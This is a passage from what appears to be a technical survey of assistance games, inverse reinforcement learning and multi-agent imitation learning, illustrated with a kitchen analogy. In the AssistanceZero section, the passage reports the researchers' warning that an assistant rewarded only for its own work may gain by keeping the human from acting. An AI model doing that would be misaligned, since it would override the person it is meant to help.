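*Training an Interactive Helper* (Woodward, Finn and Hausman, 2019) describes a smaller experiment in which the use of stillness is easier to follow. Objects appear alternately at the two ends of a row of five cells. The principal collects the first object if it is the good kind. Otherwise the principal doesn't move, and the assistant infers that the other kind is good. Later in the same task, the principal also stays still when a *good* object is right beside it, and waits for the assistant to cross the grid and pick it up. Stillness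 therefore means at first that the object is unwanted, and later that it is left for the assistant. The trained assistant responds correctly in both cases. With its help, the principal took 4 actions per task instead of 29, and the reward rose from 5.99 to 9.29, out of an expected maximum of about 10.

The researchers also noticed that the principal occasionally signalled again after the assistant had done something unhelpful, which they interpret as a sign that the principal was monitoring the assistant. They do not report how often the principal did this, so the evidence that it learned to correct mistakes is weaker than the evidence that it learned to delegate.

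Questions emerged when the principal couldn't tell whether the assistant needed information. In this version of Woodward and colleagues' experiment, one object sits in an L-shaped corridor, each agent sees only the neighbouring cells, and the assistant already knows the target in half of the tasks. The principal is penalised 0.1 for moving, so it has no reason to volunteer information. An assistant that doesn't know the target moves to where the principal can see it, which works as a question. The principal then walks until it can see the object, and takes one more step towards it only if the object is worth collecting.

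These exchanges work only if both sides understand them, and the agents had learned them from each other. To see whether an assistant could also learn from people, Woodward and colleagues had ten participants play the fruit game, 20 times with an assistant and 20 times alone. Participants averaged 3.8 alone and 4.2 with an assistant. The same assistants scored 4.6 with the principals they had trained with.

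Most of the difference came from the 12% of games in which the assistant misunderstood the person and collected the wrong fruit throughout. Without those games, the average with people was 4.7, about the same as with the trained principals, although the researchers removed failures only from the games with people. They attributed the misunderstandings to the agents having adapted too closely to each other. In another experiment, for example, each pair tended to start every task by moving in the same direction, but that direction differed between pairs. The people in the fruit game knew which fruit to collect and wanted to collect it, so the first two premises held and the fourth failed.

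In all of this work, both agents receive one joint reward in training and in testing, so they always share a goal. The experiments therefore rely on the shared-intent assumption but can't test it. An assistant trained only with principals who share its goal has had no reason to learn to check whether a principal's goal is different.

### Inferring one house out of 10^400

With two kinds of fruit, there are only two possible goals. In *AssistanceZero*, Laidlaw, Bronstein and colleagues (2025) built an assistance game with about $10^{400}$ possible goals. A human and an assistant build a house together in a simplified version of the video game Minecraft, on an 11 × 10 × 10 grid where each location is empty or holds one of nine types of block. Only the human can see the plan for the house. Both players gain 1 point for each correct placement or removal of a block and lose 1 point for each incorrect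 one.

No program can keep a separate probability for every house. The assistant's neural network instead predicts, for each of the 1,100 locations, how likely each type of block is. That takes 11,000 numbers, and it is enough to work out the expected reward of placing a block, because the reward depends on the plan at that one location. If the network gives probability $p$ to stone at an empty location, placing stone there has an expected reward of

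$$p \times 1 + (1-p)\times(-1) = 2p - 1,$$

which is positive once $p$ is above one half. Some jobs reach that level early. To dig out the foundation, for instance, the assistant only has to see the human mark its outline.

AssistanceZero extends AlphaZero, a program that reached a superhuman level at chess and Go by searching through possible continuations. AlphaZero is given the rules and the winning condition, but an assistant isn't told what the human will do next or which house earns the reward. AssistanceZero's neural network therefore predicts both for use in the search.

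Each pass of the search starts by picking an action for the assistant, favouring those that have done well in earlier passes or that it has rarely tried. It then samples a human reply from the predicted probabilities, updates the state, and computes the expected reward over the possible houses. It repeats this until it reaches a situation it has not searched before, where the network estimates the remaining reward. It uses the total to revise its estimates for the actions along the way. The predictions for later situations take the simulated replies into account, so the assistant can in principle prefer an action because the human's response to it would reveal something.

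During training, the network learns to choose the actions that the search favoured and to predict the reward that followed. It also learns to predict the real plan and the human's real actions, both of which the simulator records.

Laidlaw and colleagues compared this with PPO, the standard policy-gradient method, which has to learn from the reward alone both what the house is likely to be and how to help. Each assistant worked for 1,000 episodes with a program that imitates human builders, on houses the assistant had not seen in training.

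| Assistant | House completed | Human's building actions | Share built by assistant |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 70.8% | 200 | – |
| PPO with memory | 71.6% | 203 | 0.0% |
| Best version of PPO | 74.1% | 191 | 7.2% |
| AssistanceZero | 79.8% | 158 | 27.0% |

Early in training, most of the blocks PPO places are wrong, so it learns to build almost nothing. The best version of PPO did better partly because the researchers rewarded it only for its own work and not for the human's. The two players then no longer have a common payoff, even though they are building the same house. The researchers warn that rewarding an assistant this way could be dangerous, since it may gain by keeping the human from acting so that it can place the blocks itself.

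AssistanceZero did just as well when search was switched off after training and the network chose actions directly, so its lead doesn't come from doing more computation before each action.

They also tested which model of the human an assistant should train with, a question that bears directly on the fourth premise. They recorded five people building houses in 18 sessions and compared eight models. Two were trained only to maximise reward, and one of those approximates the noisily rational partner of standard IRL. Both predicted people's next actions poorly, and after three minutes they had finished about 80% of a house, while people had finished 25%. Assistants that trained with these two did worst when paired with the other models. The best training partner combined behavioural cloning with search. It predicted people's actions almost as well as cloning alone and built at about the human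 pace.

An assistant trained with that partner then worked with 16 people. Each person built the same house five times. After a practice build, they built it alone, with AssistanceZero, with an expert human helper, and with a network trained to imitate such a helper, in random order. People needed significantly fewer building actions with AssistanceZero than alone. They rated its helpfulness at 3.1 out of 5, compared with 4.0 for the human expert and 1.7 for the imitation network.

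Participants were particularly impressed by how the assistant handled corrections. In one case, it had built the walls too high. When the human broke a single block, the assistant inferred the right height and removed the other extra blocks. If it had learned only that this one block was wrong, the human would have had to remove the rest.

Although this study used real people, it didn't test the shared-intent assumption either, because the researchers told each participant which house to build and scored the assistant on the same house. The study did test whether the assistant's model of its partner, learned from simulated builders, is good enough for real people.

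### Adopting a teammate's reward

*Learning to Collaborate with Unknown Agents in the Absence of Reward* (Zhang, Zhou and colleagues, 2025) introduces STUN, a method in which agents explicitly adopt a partner's goal. The agents join a team whose reward they can't see, infer that reward from the team's behaviour, and then act on it as if it were their own.

To judge how well a candidate reward $R$ explains an observation $o$ and action $a$, STUN consults $m$ recorded examples. Each example has an observation $o_j$, an action $a_j$ and the reward $R_j$ that produced them. The estimated likelihood is

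$$\hat p(o,a \mid R) \;\propto\; \sum_{j=1}^{m} K\big((o,a),(o_j,a_j)\big)\,\frac{K_R(R,R_j)}{\sum_{l} K_R(R,R_l)},$$

where $K$ and $K_R$ are similarity scores that shrink with distance. In other words, a reward explains an action well if agents with similar rewards did similar things in similar situations. A helper who has worked with many cooks can do this from memory, by recalling what they were making when they reached for the butter. She doesn't have to work out the best way to cook every dish on the menu, a step that makes many other Bayesian IRL methods slow.

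Before joining the team, STUN trains beside simulated partners with randomly chosen rewards and learns a policy that takes the partner's reward as an input. Once it has estimated the new partner's reward, it feeds the estimate into this policy and needs no further training.

Zhang and colleagues argue that the estimate should be right on average, and that using the single most probable reward can lead to worse decisions. They also prove that learning from the inferred rewards leads to the best policy, but the proof relies on a result that assumes unlimited examples and observations. In that limit, the prediction of the partner's behaviour becomes exact, but rewards that lead to the same behaviour remain indistinguishable, as in ordinary IRL.

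STUN played StarCraft battles with partners whose hidden rewards ranged from conservative (keep friendly units healthy) to aggressive (damage the enemy). On one map, it played with eleven kinds of partner, including mixed teams and agents trained by other methods, and averaged 2.31 on the partners' own reward. Agents that always played aggressively averaged 2.07, and the best agents trained on many rewards without inferring the current one averaged 1.80. STUN had the highest score with nine of the eleven partners. In a separate predator-and-prey game, where the partners changed their behaviour every 20 epochs, STUN adapted in 5 to 10 epochs.

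These scores measure how much of the partner's reward the team earned. STUN's agents have no goal of their own that could conflict with that reward, so adopting it is correct by definition. The experiments therefore test how well the agents infer the partner's reward, but not whether they should assume a shared goal.

### Recognising a familiar team and its task

A learner that has met its possible partners before can choose from a list of them. In *RecBayes*, Ribeiro, Oren and colleagues (2025) study an agent that replaces one member of an existing team without knowing which team it has joined or what the team's task is. The agent sees only a five-by-five area around itself and never receives its teammates' actions as data.

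Beforehand, the agent practises with every combination of team and task on the list. It learns a policy for each one and saves its own actions and observations, labelled with the combination. A neural network with a memory then learns to predict the label from a growing sequence of actions and observations. When the agent joins a team, it mixes its policies according to the network's current probabilities:

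$$\pi(a \mid h_t) = \sum_{k} p(k \mid h_t)\, \pi^k(a \mid h_t),$$

where $k$ stands for one combination of team and task. A helper who is 70% sure that she is with the careful cook and making soup would do what that calls for 70% of the time.

The two test games were a foraging game and a predator-and-prey game, each on a smaller and a larger grid. The teams differed in how they chose and approached their targets. The tasks differed in which side each agent had to approach from, so identifying the task mostly meant finding out where each agent should stand. The table gives the average number of steps to finish when the agent knew neither the team nor the task. The ranges cover two versions of the method that use different learning algorithms.

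| Game | Original teammate | Agent told team and task | RecBayes | Random agent |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Foraging, 7 × 7 | 7.7 | 7.6–7.7 | 12.0–14.1 | 168 |
| Predators and prey, 7 × 7 | 12.6 | 10.0–10.7 | 15.7–16.8 | 209 |
| Foraging, 10 × 10 | 10.3 | 18.8–26.7 | 35.5–37.4 | 339 |
| Predators and prey, 10 × 10 | 25.0 | 17.9–25.0 | 26.3–34.4 | 353 |

Ribeiro and colleagues describe these results as near-optimal. On their scale, a random agent scores 0 and the original teammate scores 1, and RecBayes scores between 0.92 and 0.99. But a random agent is so slow that large differences in completion time change the score only slightly. In the larger foraging game, a team with RecBayes takes more than three times as long as the original team and still scores 0.92.

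The network identified tasks sooner than it identified teams, but the agent's three weakest results, between 0.85 and 0.89, all came from experiments where it knew the team and had to work out the task. Ribeiro and colleagues suggest that being unsure of the task does more harm than being unsure of the team. In the kitchen, cooking the wrong dish for a few minutes would probably be worse than misjudging a colleague's habits for the same time.

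The shared goal is again built into the method. The agent learned each policy on the list for helping with a particular task, so it adopts a task as soon as it recognises it. The method also assumes that the right combination is on the list. The probabilities always add up to 1, so a helper whose list contains only soup and salad will become confident of one or the other even if her colleague is making an omelette.

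### Choosing actions that make the partner's response informative

A learner that influences its partner's actions can use that influence to learn more about the shared reward. *Interactive inverse reinforcement learning* is the study of how to do this. Kleine Büning and colleagues treat the learner partly as a designer of environments, because the policy it commits to, such as which doors in the maze to unlock, determines the situation the human faces. They ask which environments let the learner infer the shared reward quickly while still cooperating well with the human.

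Where the helper puts the ingredients affects how much she learns from her colleague's choice. Suppose that he is noisily rational with $\beta = 1$, that the ingredient he needs (bread for soup, lettuce for salad) is worth 1 more to him than the other, and that whatever is by his elbow is worth an extra 2 because it saves him a walk. If she leaves bread by his elbow and lettuce across the room, he takes the bread 95% of the time when he wants soup and 73% of the time when he wants salad, so seeing him take it raises her belief in soup only from 50% to 57%. If she puts both ingredients equally far away, he takes the bread 73% of the time for soup and 27% for salad, and seeing him take it raises her belief in soup to 73%. Her best guess after seeing one choice is right 61% of the time with the first layout and 73% with the second.

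The second layout means some extra walking for him tonight, which is worthwhile if he will be making the same dish all week but not if only one dish remains to be made. Kleine Büning and colleagues therefore consider both the short and the long term. In their experiments, a learner that could interact in this way estimated the reward much better than one in the standard IRL setting. Their work also uses the shared-goal assumption, since the two agents have a joint reward by construction.

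Mao, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *Interactive Inverse Reinforcement Learning of Interaction Scenarios via Bi-level Optimization*, do test it. Their learner can observe its own reward, which may differ from its partner's. Their method alternates between estimating the partner's reward from the pair's recent interactions and adjusting the learner's behavior to earn more of its own reward. Each adjustment changes how the partner behaves, which provides new data for the next estimate. They compared this method with the cooperative method of Kleine Büning and colleagues, which assumes that the two rewards are identical, and with an IRL method that learns from fixed recordings. The table gives the learner's total reward in two of their four environments.

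| Method | StarCraft, same reward | Robot and human navigating, different rewards |
|---|---|---|
| Both rewards known | 19.0 | −20.2 |
| Mao and colleagues' method | 18.9 | −21.1 |
| Assumes identical rewards | 18.9 | −54.2 |
| Learns from fixed recordings | 17.6 | −101.5 |

Assuming that the robot and the human had the same reward did not hurt performance when this was true, but when their rewards differed, it greatly reduced the robot's total reward and lowered the human's from −13.0 to −38.1. Learning from fixed recordings did worse than the other methods in both environments, even where the goal was shared. Mao and colleagues attribute this to the method ignoring how the two agents influence each other.

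The scores come from simulating both agents with the inferred rewards, so a wrong inference changes the simulated partner's behaviour as well as the learner's, and can raise or lower the scores. In a third environment, a game of deception, wrongly assuming identical rewards gave both sides higher totals than when the rewards were known, because the simulated opponent no longer played like the real one.

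## Why copying the partner can fail even when the goal is shared

Two agents can have the same reward and still need to act differently. The fifth premise is that what is right for the partner is also right for the learner, and two small games show when this holds.

In the first game, two cooks are making a soup that needs sliced onions and grated cheese, and each has time for one job. The team earns 1 if they do different jobs and 0 if they do the same one. In the second game, two drivers approach each other on a narrow road. They earn 1 if both keep to their left or both keep to their right, and 0 otherwise.

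| Game | Partner's choice | Learner copies | Learner does the opposite |
|---|---|---|---|
| Onions and cheese | Slices onions | 0 | 1 |
| Two drivers | Keeps left | 1 | 0 |

Both games have a common payoff. A learner that knows the reward $r$ and sees the partner's action $a_P$ should choose

$$a_L = \arg\max_a\, r(a_P, a).$$

Under this rule, the helper grates cheese and the driver keeps left. A learner that copies its partner acts correctly only in the driving example. So a shared goal lets the learner adopt its partner's reward function, but not necessarily its policy.

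Behavioural cloning copies what the partner did in each *state*, but this doesn't solve the problem. The colleague was never in a kitchen where somebody else was already slicing the onions, so the helper has no recorded action to copy in that state, and the clone's action there is a guess.

### What a partner's choice of job reveals

The helper can only apply the rule if she knows the reward, and a partner who takes one job may value only that job or may value both and have picked one. Suppose the order is equally likely to need only onions, in which case a second person slicing would help, or to need both onions and cheese. If it needs only onions, her colleague always slices. If it needs both, he picks a job at random. After seeing him slice, the probability that only onions matter is

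$$\frac{0.5 \times 1}{0.5 \times 1 + 0.5 \times 0.5} = \frac{2}{3}.$$

If she earns 1 for joining the right job and 0 for joining the wrong one, she should slice too. But copying her partner is a mistake whenever the order needs both jobs done.

Watching for longer can make the mistake more likely. If the same order comes in on four nights and he slices every time, she calculates a 94% probability that only onions matter. But he would also slice every night if he and his previous helper had agreed that onions were his job. Her calculation assumes he chooses afresh each time, so she would mistake a settled role for a preference.

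She would learn more by starting on the onions before he does. If only onions matter, he will join her, and if both matter, he will go to the cheese.

### Teams that divide the work in different ways

Recordings that show every role can still mislead a learner if the team did not always divide the work in the same way. Suppose two cooks make soup together. On half the nights the first cook slices and the second grates, and on the other half they swap. If a separate clone is trained to copy each cook, each clone slices half the time, whatever the other does. The two clones therefore do the same job on half of all nights and fail, even though the cooks succeeded on every recorded night.

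*Hierarchical Imitation Learning of Team Behavior from Heterogeneous Demonstrations* (Seo and Unhelkar, 2025) addresses this problem with a method called DTIL, which gives each team member a two-level policy. The upper level, $\zeta(x \mid o, x^-)$, chooses a subtask $x$ from the member's observation $o$ and previous subtask $x^-$. The lower level, $\pi(a \mid o, x)$, chooses an action $a$ for that subtask from the same observation. In the kitchen, the upper level would choose whether to slice or grate, and the lower level would move the knife.

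The recordings contain observations and actions, but not what each person was trying to do. DTIL therefore alternates between two steps. It first infers the most likely sequence of subtasks for each person, given the current policies. It then runs the learned team on the task and adjusts both levels of the policies so that the team's observations, subtasks and actions occur about as often as in the recordings. People can also label the subtasks in some of the recordings.

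The table gives average rewards over three trials. In the first two tasks, a pair has to cover two or three work sites while each member sees only its own surroundings. Movers and Flood also involve pairs with limited views.

| Method | Two sites | Three sites | Movers | Flood |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Demonstrators | 24.1 | 28.7 | −99 | 4.6 |
| Behavioural cloning | 9.6 | 11.8 | −150 | 0.0 |
| Similar method without subtasks | 14.7 | 27.8 | −107 | 5.6 |
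| DTIL, no labels | 16.8 | 27.0 | −108 | 5.4 |
| DTIL, 20% of subtasks labelled | 21.6 | 27.3 | −99 | 4.9 |

In three of the four tasks, the method without subtasks did about as well as DTIL. Seo and Unhelkar think these tasks are simple enough that a learner can learn one good way of working from the recordings and ignore the rest. But a learner that knows only one way of dividing the work may be a poor partner for someone who divides it differently.

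To coordinate with such a person, the learner has to recognise which job they have taken. With 20% of the labels, DTIL identified a demonstrator's current subtask 57% to 78% of the time, depending on the task and the team member, compared with 25% to 50% for guessing. An older method that works only in small environments did better in Movers, at about 90%. Seo and Unhelkar scored teams made up entirely of learned agents, so their results don't show how well one such agent would work with a person.

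### Taking one person's place

Sengadu Suresh, Gui and Doshi (2023), in *Dec-AIRL*, recorded four pairs of people sorting imitation onions on a conveyor. Each person picked up an onion, inspected it, and either put it back or threw it in a bin. From 40 recorded rounds, their method learned a reward function for the team and a policy for each of the two positions. A robot arm then took one position beside a person, using only the policy for that position.

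The robot may not see everything the person opposite can, such as a blemish the person has found on the far side of an onion. Two earlier methods, Co-GAIL and MA-AIRL, learn policies that depend on the complete state of the task, including the other sorter's judgement of their onion. Those policies work in training, where this information is available, but on the real line the robot has to guess it. In one case, the robot put its onion back on the conveyor, wrongly expecting the person to throw theirs away. The person put theirs back at the same moment, and the two got in each other's way.

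Dec-AIRL lets each policy depend only on what the agent in that role can observe. Over 2,304 states of the sorting task, its best policy led to 27 such conflicts, compared with 96 for MA-AIRL and 153 for Co-GAIL. In five sessions with a real robot and a person, the team using Dec-AIRL caught 75% of the blemished onions, while the team using MA-AIRL caught 60% and a human pair caught all of them. Each session had only ten onions, so the difference between the two robot teams was about one onion per session. The people working with the robot followed a fixed routine, so the experiment didn't test whether the robot could adapt to a partner who worked differently from the recorded pairs.

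### Different abilities, and wrong beliefs about them

Differences in ability cause a similar problem. Suppose the helper's colleague can carry a full stockpot across the kitchen by hand and get it there safely 95% of the time, while she would succeed only 60% of the time. A trolley gets it there safely 90% of the time for either of them, but it is slower. If safe arrival is worth 1 and the delay reduces the value by 0.1, carrying the pot has an expected value of 0.95 for him and 0.6 for her, and the trolley has an expected value of 0.8 for both, so she should use the trolley even though he is right to carry the pot.

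As with the trainee who burned his loaves, she has to consider her partner's abilities when she interprets what he did. If she assumes he is no stronger than she is, she may conclude he left the trolley because he was in a great hurry, and rush everything else that evening.

His choices also depend on what he believes about her abilities, and he may be wrong. Suppose the soup can start once the onions and cheese are both ready, and that the jobs take the following number of minutes.

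| | Slicing | Grating |
|---|---|---|
| Colleague | 10 | 10 |
| Helper | 6 | 12 |
| Helper, as her colleague imagines | 20 | 12 |

The best plan is for her to slice while he grates, which takes 10 minutes. He thinks that plan would take 20 minutes and that swapping tasks would take 12, so he starts slicing.

If she assumes that he knows how fast she is, she has to find some other reason for his choice. Slicing would be the better job for him only if grating took him more than 12 minutes, so she concludes that he is slow with a grater. She lets him keep the onions and grates the cheese herself. She never slices and he never grates, so neither finds out how fast the other would be, and the soup starts two minutes late every night.

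They share a payoff, both know the order, and each acts sensibly given what they believe. Her mistake is in the fourth premise, the model of why he acts, and it leads her to a wrong conclusion about the fifth. To avoid it, she would have to treat his action as depending on the goal, his own abilities and what he thinks hers are. She could ask him what he thinks she can do, or correct his belief by slicing an onion where he can see her.

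### Demonstrations that belong to the same convention

In the driving game, keeping left and keeping right are equally good conventions, so a learner has to find out which one its partner follows. It can learn this from one recording of each driver, even if the recordings were made at different times, as long as both were made in the same country.

*DM²* (Wang, Durugkar and colleagues, 2022) found something similar in StarCraft battles. The method was tested on three tasks: five marines fight six enemy marines, three stalkers fight four zealots, and three stalkers fight three zealots. Each unit is a separate agent that learns by itself, without communicating, and sees only what is near it. All agents receive a reward when the team kills an enemy or wins the battle.

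Each agent also gets a set of recordings of one member of an expert team. A classifier learns to tell the situations in the recordings from those that the agent gets into, and the agent receives an extra reward for getting into situations that look like the expert's. Its total reward is

$$r_i = r_{\text{team}} + c\, r_{i,\text{match}},$$

where $c$ was 0.3 in two of the tasks and 0.05 in the battle against four zealots. The recordings contain no actions. An agent therefore learns where its expert tended to be and what was happening around it, and has to find out for itself how to get there.

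In all three tasks, averaged over five runs, agents with recordings learned significantly faster than agents with only the team reward. The experts did not have to be very good, since Wang and colleagues took many of the recordings from teams still in training, and the learners went on to win more often than those teams had. Better recordings helped more, but the benefit soon levelled off.

An experiment on the marines task tested whether the experts' skill or their coordination mattered more. The experts had trained either as one team or in separate teams of similar quality, and their recordings came either from the same battles or from different ones. Whether the experts had trained together made the greatest difference to how well the agents learned, while using recordings from different battles made no significant difference. Similarly, a helper could learn from watching one cook on Monday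 and his usual partner on Thursday, but two good cooks from different restaurants might mislead the helper.

To illustrate why copying can fail, Wang and colleagues use a grid of four tiles, each with room for one agent. If two agents each have a recording of their own expert standing on tile A, they can't both match what they saw, even though each recording is a good demonstration by itself. Wang and colleagues also prove that if the experts could have produced all the recordings at the same time, agents that take turns improving their match with their own experts will end up with the experts' joint policy. The proof assumes, among other things, that the agents have some chance of visiting every state throughout training.

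These agents had an advantage over the helper because they received the team reward. When Wang and colleagues removed the team reward and left only the reward for matching, the agents won far less often than agents that had the team reward but no recordings.

A learner can visit the same states as the experts, just as often, and still perform very badly. *Matching Multiple Experts* (Bergerault, Cevher and Mehr, 2026) gives an example in a game with three states, where two agents share every reward. The two experts always choose the same action as each other, visit the three states equally often, and earn an average of 2/3 per step. A pair that always chooses different actions also visits the states equally often, but loses 1 at every step. A learner that sees the team reward could tell these pairs apart immediately, but one that sees no rewards has to see the actions as well as the states.

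### When a member of the team does something unexpected

A helper who has seen the actions, learned the right role and followed the right convention can still fail in situations her predecessor never faced while she was watching. On every ordinary night, the soup is as good as it was with him. But if her colleague drops the pot, she has no example to copy, even though her predecessor would have known what to do.

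Tang, Fang and colleagues (2024), in *Multi-Agent Imitation Learning*, describe this problem with the phrase "value is easy, regret is hard". They study a mediator that privately recommends an action to each member of a group, much as a navigation app recommends routes to drivers. It learns what to recommend from recordings of an expert mediator. Let $J_i(\sigma)$ be the total reward that member $i$ can expect when everybody follows the recommendations $\sigma$, and let $\sigma_E$ be the expert's recommendations. The *value gap* is

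$$\max_i \big[J_i(\sigma_E) - J_i(\sigma)\big],$$

the most that any member loses because the group has the copy instead of the expert. *Regret* here means the most that any member could gain by departing from the recommendations while everyone else follows them:

$$R(\sigma) = \max_i \max_{\phi_i} \big[J_i(\sigma, \phi_i) - J_i(\sigma)\big],$$

where $\phi_i$ is a way for member $i$ to depart. The *regret gap* is $R(\sigma) - R(\sigma_E)$.

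For a single agent, the value gap and the regret gap are always equal. With several agents, the value gap can be zero while the regret gap is about as large as the task allows. Tang and colleagues prove this with a game for two members who share every reward. The expert tells both to take action 1 at the start, which leads to a path with no rewards. If the first member takes action 2 instead, they reach a junction that appears in none of the recordings. There the expert would recommend action 3 to both, and as long as the second member follows this advice, the first can gain nothing. The copy, which has no data from the junction, happens to recommend action 1 there. If the first member then takes action 2 again, the pair reach a path on which every state gives a reward of 1. In a task of $H$ steps, the gain is $H-2$, or 18 when $H=20$.

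Because the two members share every reward, both would welcome this departure. But the recordings don't include the junction, so the copy's advice there was a guess, and in another game the same guess could have been disastrous. Even unlimited recordings of the expert would not help, because a team that follows the expert never reaches the junction.

Tang and colleagues give two ways to close the regret gap. One works if the expert visits every state at least a fraction $\beta$ of the time (here $\beta$ measures coverage, not rationality). Plain cloning then has a guarantee proportional to

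$$\frac{\epsilon\, u\, H}{\beta},$$

where $\epsilon$ is the copying error and $u$ limits how much a single wrong step can cost. If the rarest state takes up 1% of the expert's time, dividing by $\beta$ makes the bound 100 times larger. Their algorithm MALICE removes this factor by giving more weight to the recordings of states that a departure would lead to. The other way is to ask. Their algorithm BLADES works out where departures would lead, asks the expert what to recommend there, and has the same guarantee as MALICE without needing the expert to have visited every state. Both algorithms are theoretical, and the paper doesn't test them in experiments.

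Inferring a reward function is not enough by itself, and the guarantee for IRL contains the same $1/\beta$. Many rewards fit the same behaviour, and those that match at every recorded state may differ at the junction. The helper is better off if she knows the reward from the menu, because she can then work out for herself that a dropped pot means starting a new one.

*Learning Equilibria from Data* (2025) also supports the importance of coverage. Its guarantee for cloning depends on how well the recordings cover the states that would arise if one agent deviated from its policy. Bergerault and colleagues prove that matching the experts' states and actions exactly is sufficient if the experts visit every state. They also find that cloning is safer when each expert's policy is the best one whatever the others do. For example, the helper can copy washing one's hands before cooking without thinking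 about her colleague, but the best choice between the onions and the cheese depends on what her colleague does.

### Demonstrating one role at a time

A teacher can deal with differences in role and unexpected behaviour by taking the learner's place in the team. In the kitchen, the colleague would do the helper's job for an evening while she did his and made mistakes. *R2BC* (Mattson, Raveendra and colleagues, 2025) uses this idea to train teams of robots with a method called Round-Robin Behavior Cloning. A person steers one robot through a whole attempt at the task while the others act on what they have learned so far, then moves on to the next robot. Each robot learns to copy only the actions recorded from its own place, and all the robots update their policies at regular intervals.

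The fifth premise is almost guaranteed to hold here because the demonstrator has the same body, view and role as the learner. The recordings also show how to respond to a teammate's mistakes, since the other robots make many early on.

Mattson and colleagues first tested round-robin cloning on four simulated tasks for two or three robots, such as pushing a package too heavy for one robot. A trained program stood in for the person. They compared the method with joint cloning, which learned from near-perfect recordings of all the robots acting together. Round-robin cloning did as well or better in every task, even though its demonstrator controlled only one robot at a time. The results were unreliable when the other robots stood still or moved at random during the demonstrations instead of learning.

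They then collected 240 human demonstrations per task for each method in a simulator and ran the resulting policies on three real robots. A person could steer a robot up to twice per trial, for three seconds each time. The table shows how many times more reward the round-robin team earned than the jointly cloned team, with one-tailed p-values.

| Corrections allowed | Navigating to goals | Pushing a block |
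|---|---|---|
| 0 | 3.25 (p = 0.077) | 5.9 (p = 0.013) |
| 1 | 3.92 (p = 0.009) | 5.84 (p = 0.011) |
| 2 | 3.36 (p < 0.005) | 3.16 (p = 0.024) |

Each result averages only five starting positions, and the researchers gave the demonstrations themselves. For joint cloning, one person had to steer three robots at once with two game controllers, sometimes laying the controllers flat to reach all the sticks. Part of the difference therefore comes from the difficulty of demonstrating every role at once.

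## When the goal is not shared, and how a learner can find out

In nearly all the experiments so far, the learner was right to assume a shared goal because the researchers had built one into the task. Suppose instead that the goal is not shared. Diners have ordered soup, but the helper's colleague is making a salad to take home. The helper sees him wash three lettuces.

With even odds beforehand and a noisily rational partner, as in the earlier example, a helper who is certain that they share a goal becomes 95% sure that the order is salad. A more cautious helper might give sharing a probability of 80% and think that otherwise his dish has nothing to do with the order. Her probability for salad is then

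$$0.8 \times 0.95 + 0.2 \times 0.5 = 0.86.$$

The learner is less wrong, but no more suspicious that the cook's goal differs from hers. A cook filling an order and a cook pleasing himself are equally likely to be making salad, so they are equally likely to wash three lettuces. Her belief that they share a goal therefore stays at 80%, and seeing him wash more lettuces would not change it.

To test the assumption, she needs evidence about the order that doesn't come from him. Suppose she hears a waiter say what sounds like "soup", which she would hear on 90% of soup nights and 10% of salad nights. If the colleague is working on the order, the order is probably salad, and hearing "soup" is surprising. If he isn't, the order could equally well be either dish. The ratio of the two probabilities is

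$$\frac{0.953 \times 0.1 + 0.047 \times 0.9}{0.5} \approx 0.28,$$

which lowers the odds on sharing from 4:1 to about 1.1:1. The table gives the results of this calculation, along with what would happen if she had heard an equally strong clue for salad.

| What the helper has seen and heard | Salad, if certain of sharing | Salad, if 80% sure of sharing | Belief in sharing, from 80% |
|---|---|---|---|
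| Three lettuces | 95% | 86% | 80% |
| Three lettuces and a clue for soup | 69% | 41% | 52% |
| Three lettuces and a clue for salad | 99% | 98% | 87% |

After the clue for soup, the cautious helper starts making soup. The helper who is certain that the goal is shared keeps making the salad, because she can only conclude that she probably misheard.

The learner can test the assumption from her colleague's actions alone if cooks make different things for customers than for themselves. Suppose 80% of orders are for soup, but cooks taking food home are equally likely to make either dish. Three lettuces are then unusual for a cook filling an order, so seeing them lowers her belief that the goal is shared from 80% to 65%.

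This colleague misleads her by accident. He has no reason to hide what he is doing and would tell her if she asked. His private goal also matches the order half the time by chance. Things are harder for her if he gains from her mistake.

### A partner who gains from misleading

A colleague who wants the oven to himself might prefer the helper to be busy with a salad. He can wash a lettuce in front of her whatever the order is, so she learns nothing about the order from seeing him do it. She can't fix this by believing the opposite of what his actions suggest, because he could then mislead her by washing lettuce only when the order really is salad.

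Zhang, Zhang and colleagues (2019), in *Non-Cooperative Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, study the extreme case. They replace the assistance game's common payoff with opposed ones, so one player loses whatever the other gains. Their main application is computer security. The attacker knows its own intent $\theta$, such as stealing payment details or disrupting machinery, and its reward depends on $\theta$. The defender doesn't know $\theta$ and receives the negative of the attacker's reward. Both see the state and each other's actions, but neither sees any rewards during the game.

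The defender can use Bayes' rule to update its belief about the attacker's intent only if it knows the rule by which the attacker turns intent into actions. In the assistance game, an imaginary coordinator could write that rule for both players, but an attacker has no reason to agree to this arrangement. Zhang and colleagues avoid this problem with a second, imaginary game in which the attacker chooses its own intent and receives a bonus that depends on the choice. Solving that game gives the defender a strategy based on the current state and one number for each possible intent. The defender can update these numbers from the attacker's actions without knowing the attacker's strategy.

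In their small example, a thief and a guard each choose between a museum and a gallery at the same time, and they play twice. The thief gets $\theta$ for robbing the museum and $1-\theta$ for the gallery if the guard is in the other building, and half as much on average if the guard is in the same one. Old records show a thief with $\theta = 1/3$, who prefers the gallery, but the thief now has $\theta = 2/3$. A guard who trusts the records stands in the gallery both times, and the thief takes $2/3$ from the museum each time, for a total of $4/3$. A guard who starts with no opinion tosses a coin the first time, sees the thief go to the museum, and guards the museum the second time. The thief's expected total is then only $1/2 + 1/3 = 5/6$.

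Trusting the records works so badly here because they are out of date. If the thief still preferred the gallery, a guard who trusted the records would hold him to $2/3$, while a guard who started with no opinion would again allow him $5/6$.

The second guard is also easy to fool. Suppose the thief robs the gallery first, which is worth only $1/4$ to him on average. The guard concludes that he prefers the gallery and stands there, and the thief takes $2/3$ from the museum, for a total of $11/12$. Like the human with the paperclips, he has given up some immediate reward to change what an observer believes, but this time the observer is worse off. A guard therefore can't assume that the first robbery shows what the thief prefers, although even a fooled guard does better than one with outdated records.

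Zhang and colleagues tested their full method on randomly generated computer networks. At each stage, the attacker, who had one of ten possible intents, chose which weaknesses to exploit while the defender chose which to block. Attackers earned less against this method than against a defender who inferred an intent from past attacks and played the best strategy against that intent. The past attacks generally came from an attacker with a different intent, so part of the difference is due to old data misleading the defender. The researchers suggest that the defender gains because the attacker can't hide its intent forever and must eventually act on it. This helps only a defender who still has decisions to make at that point.

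### Several partners who want different things

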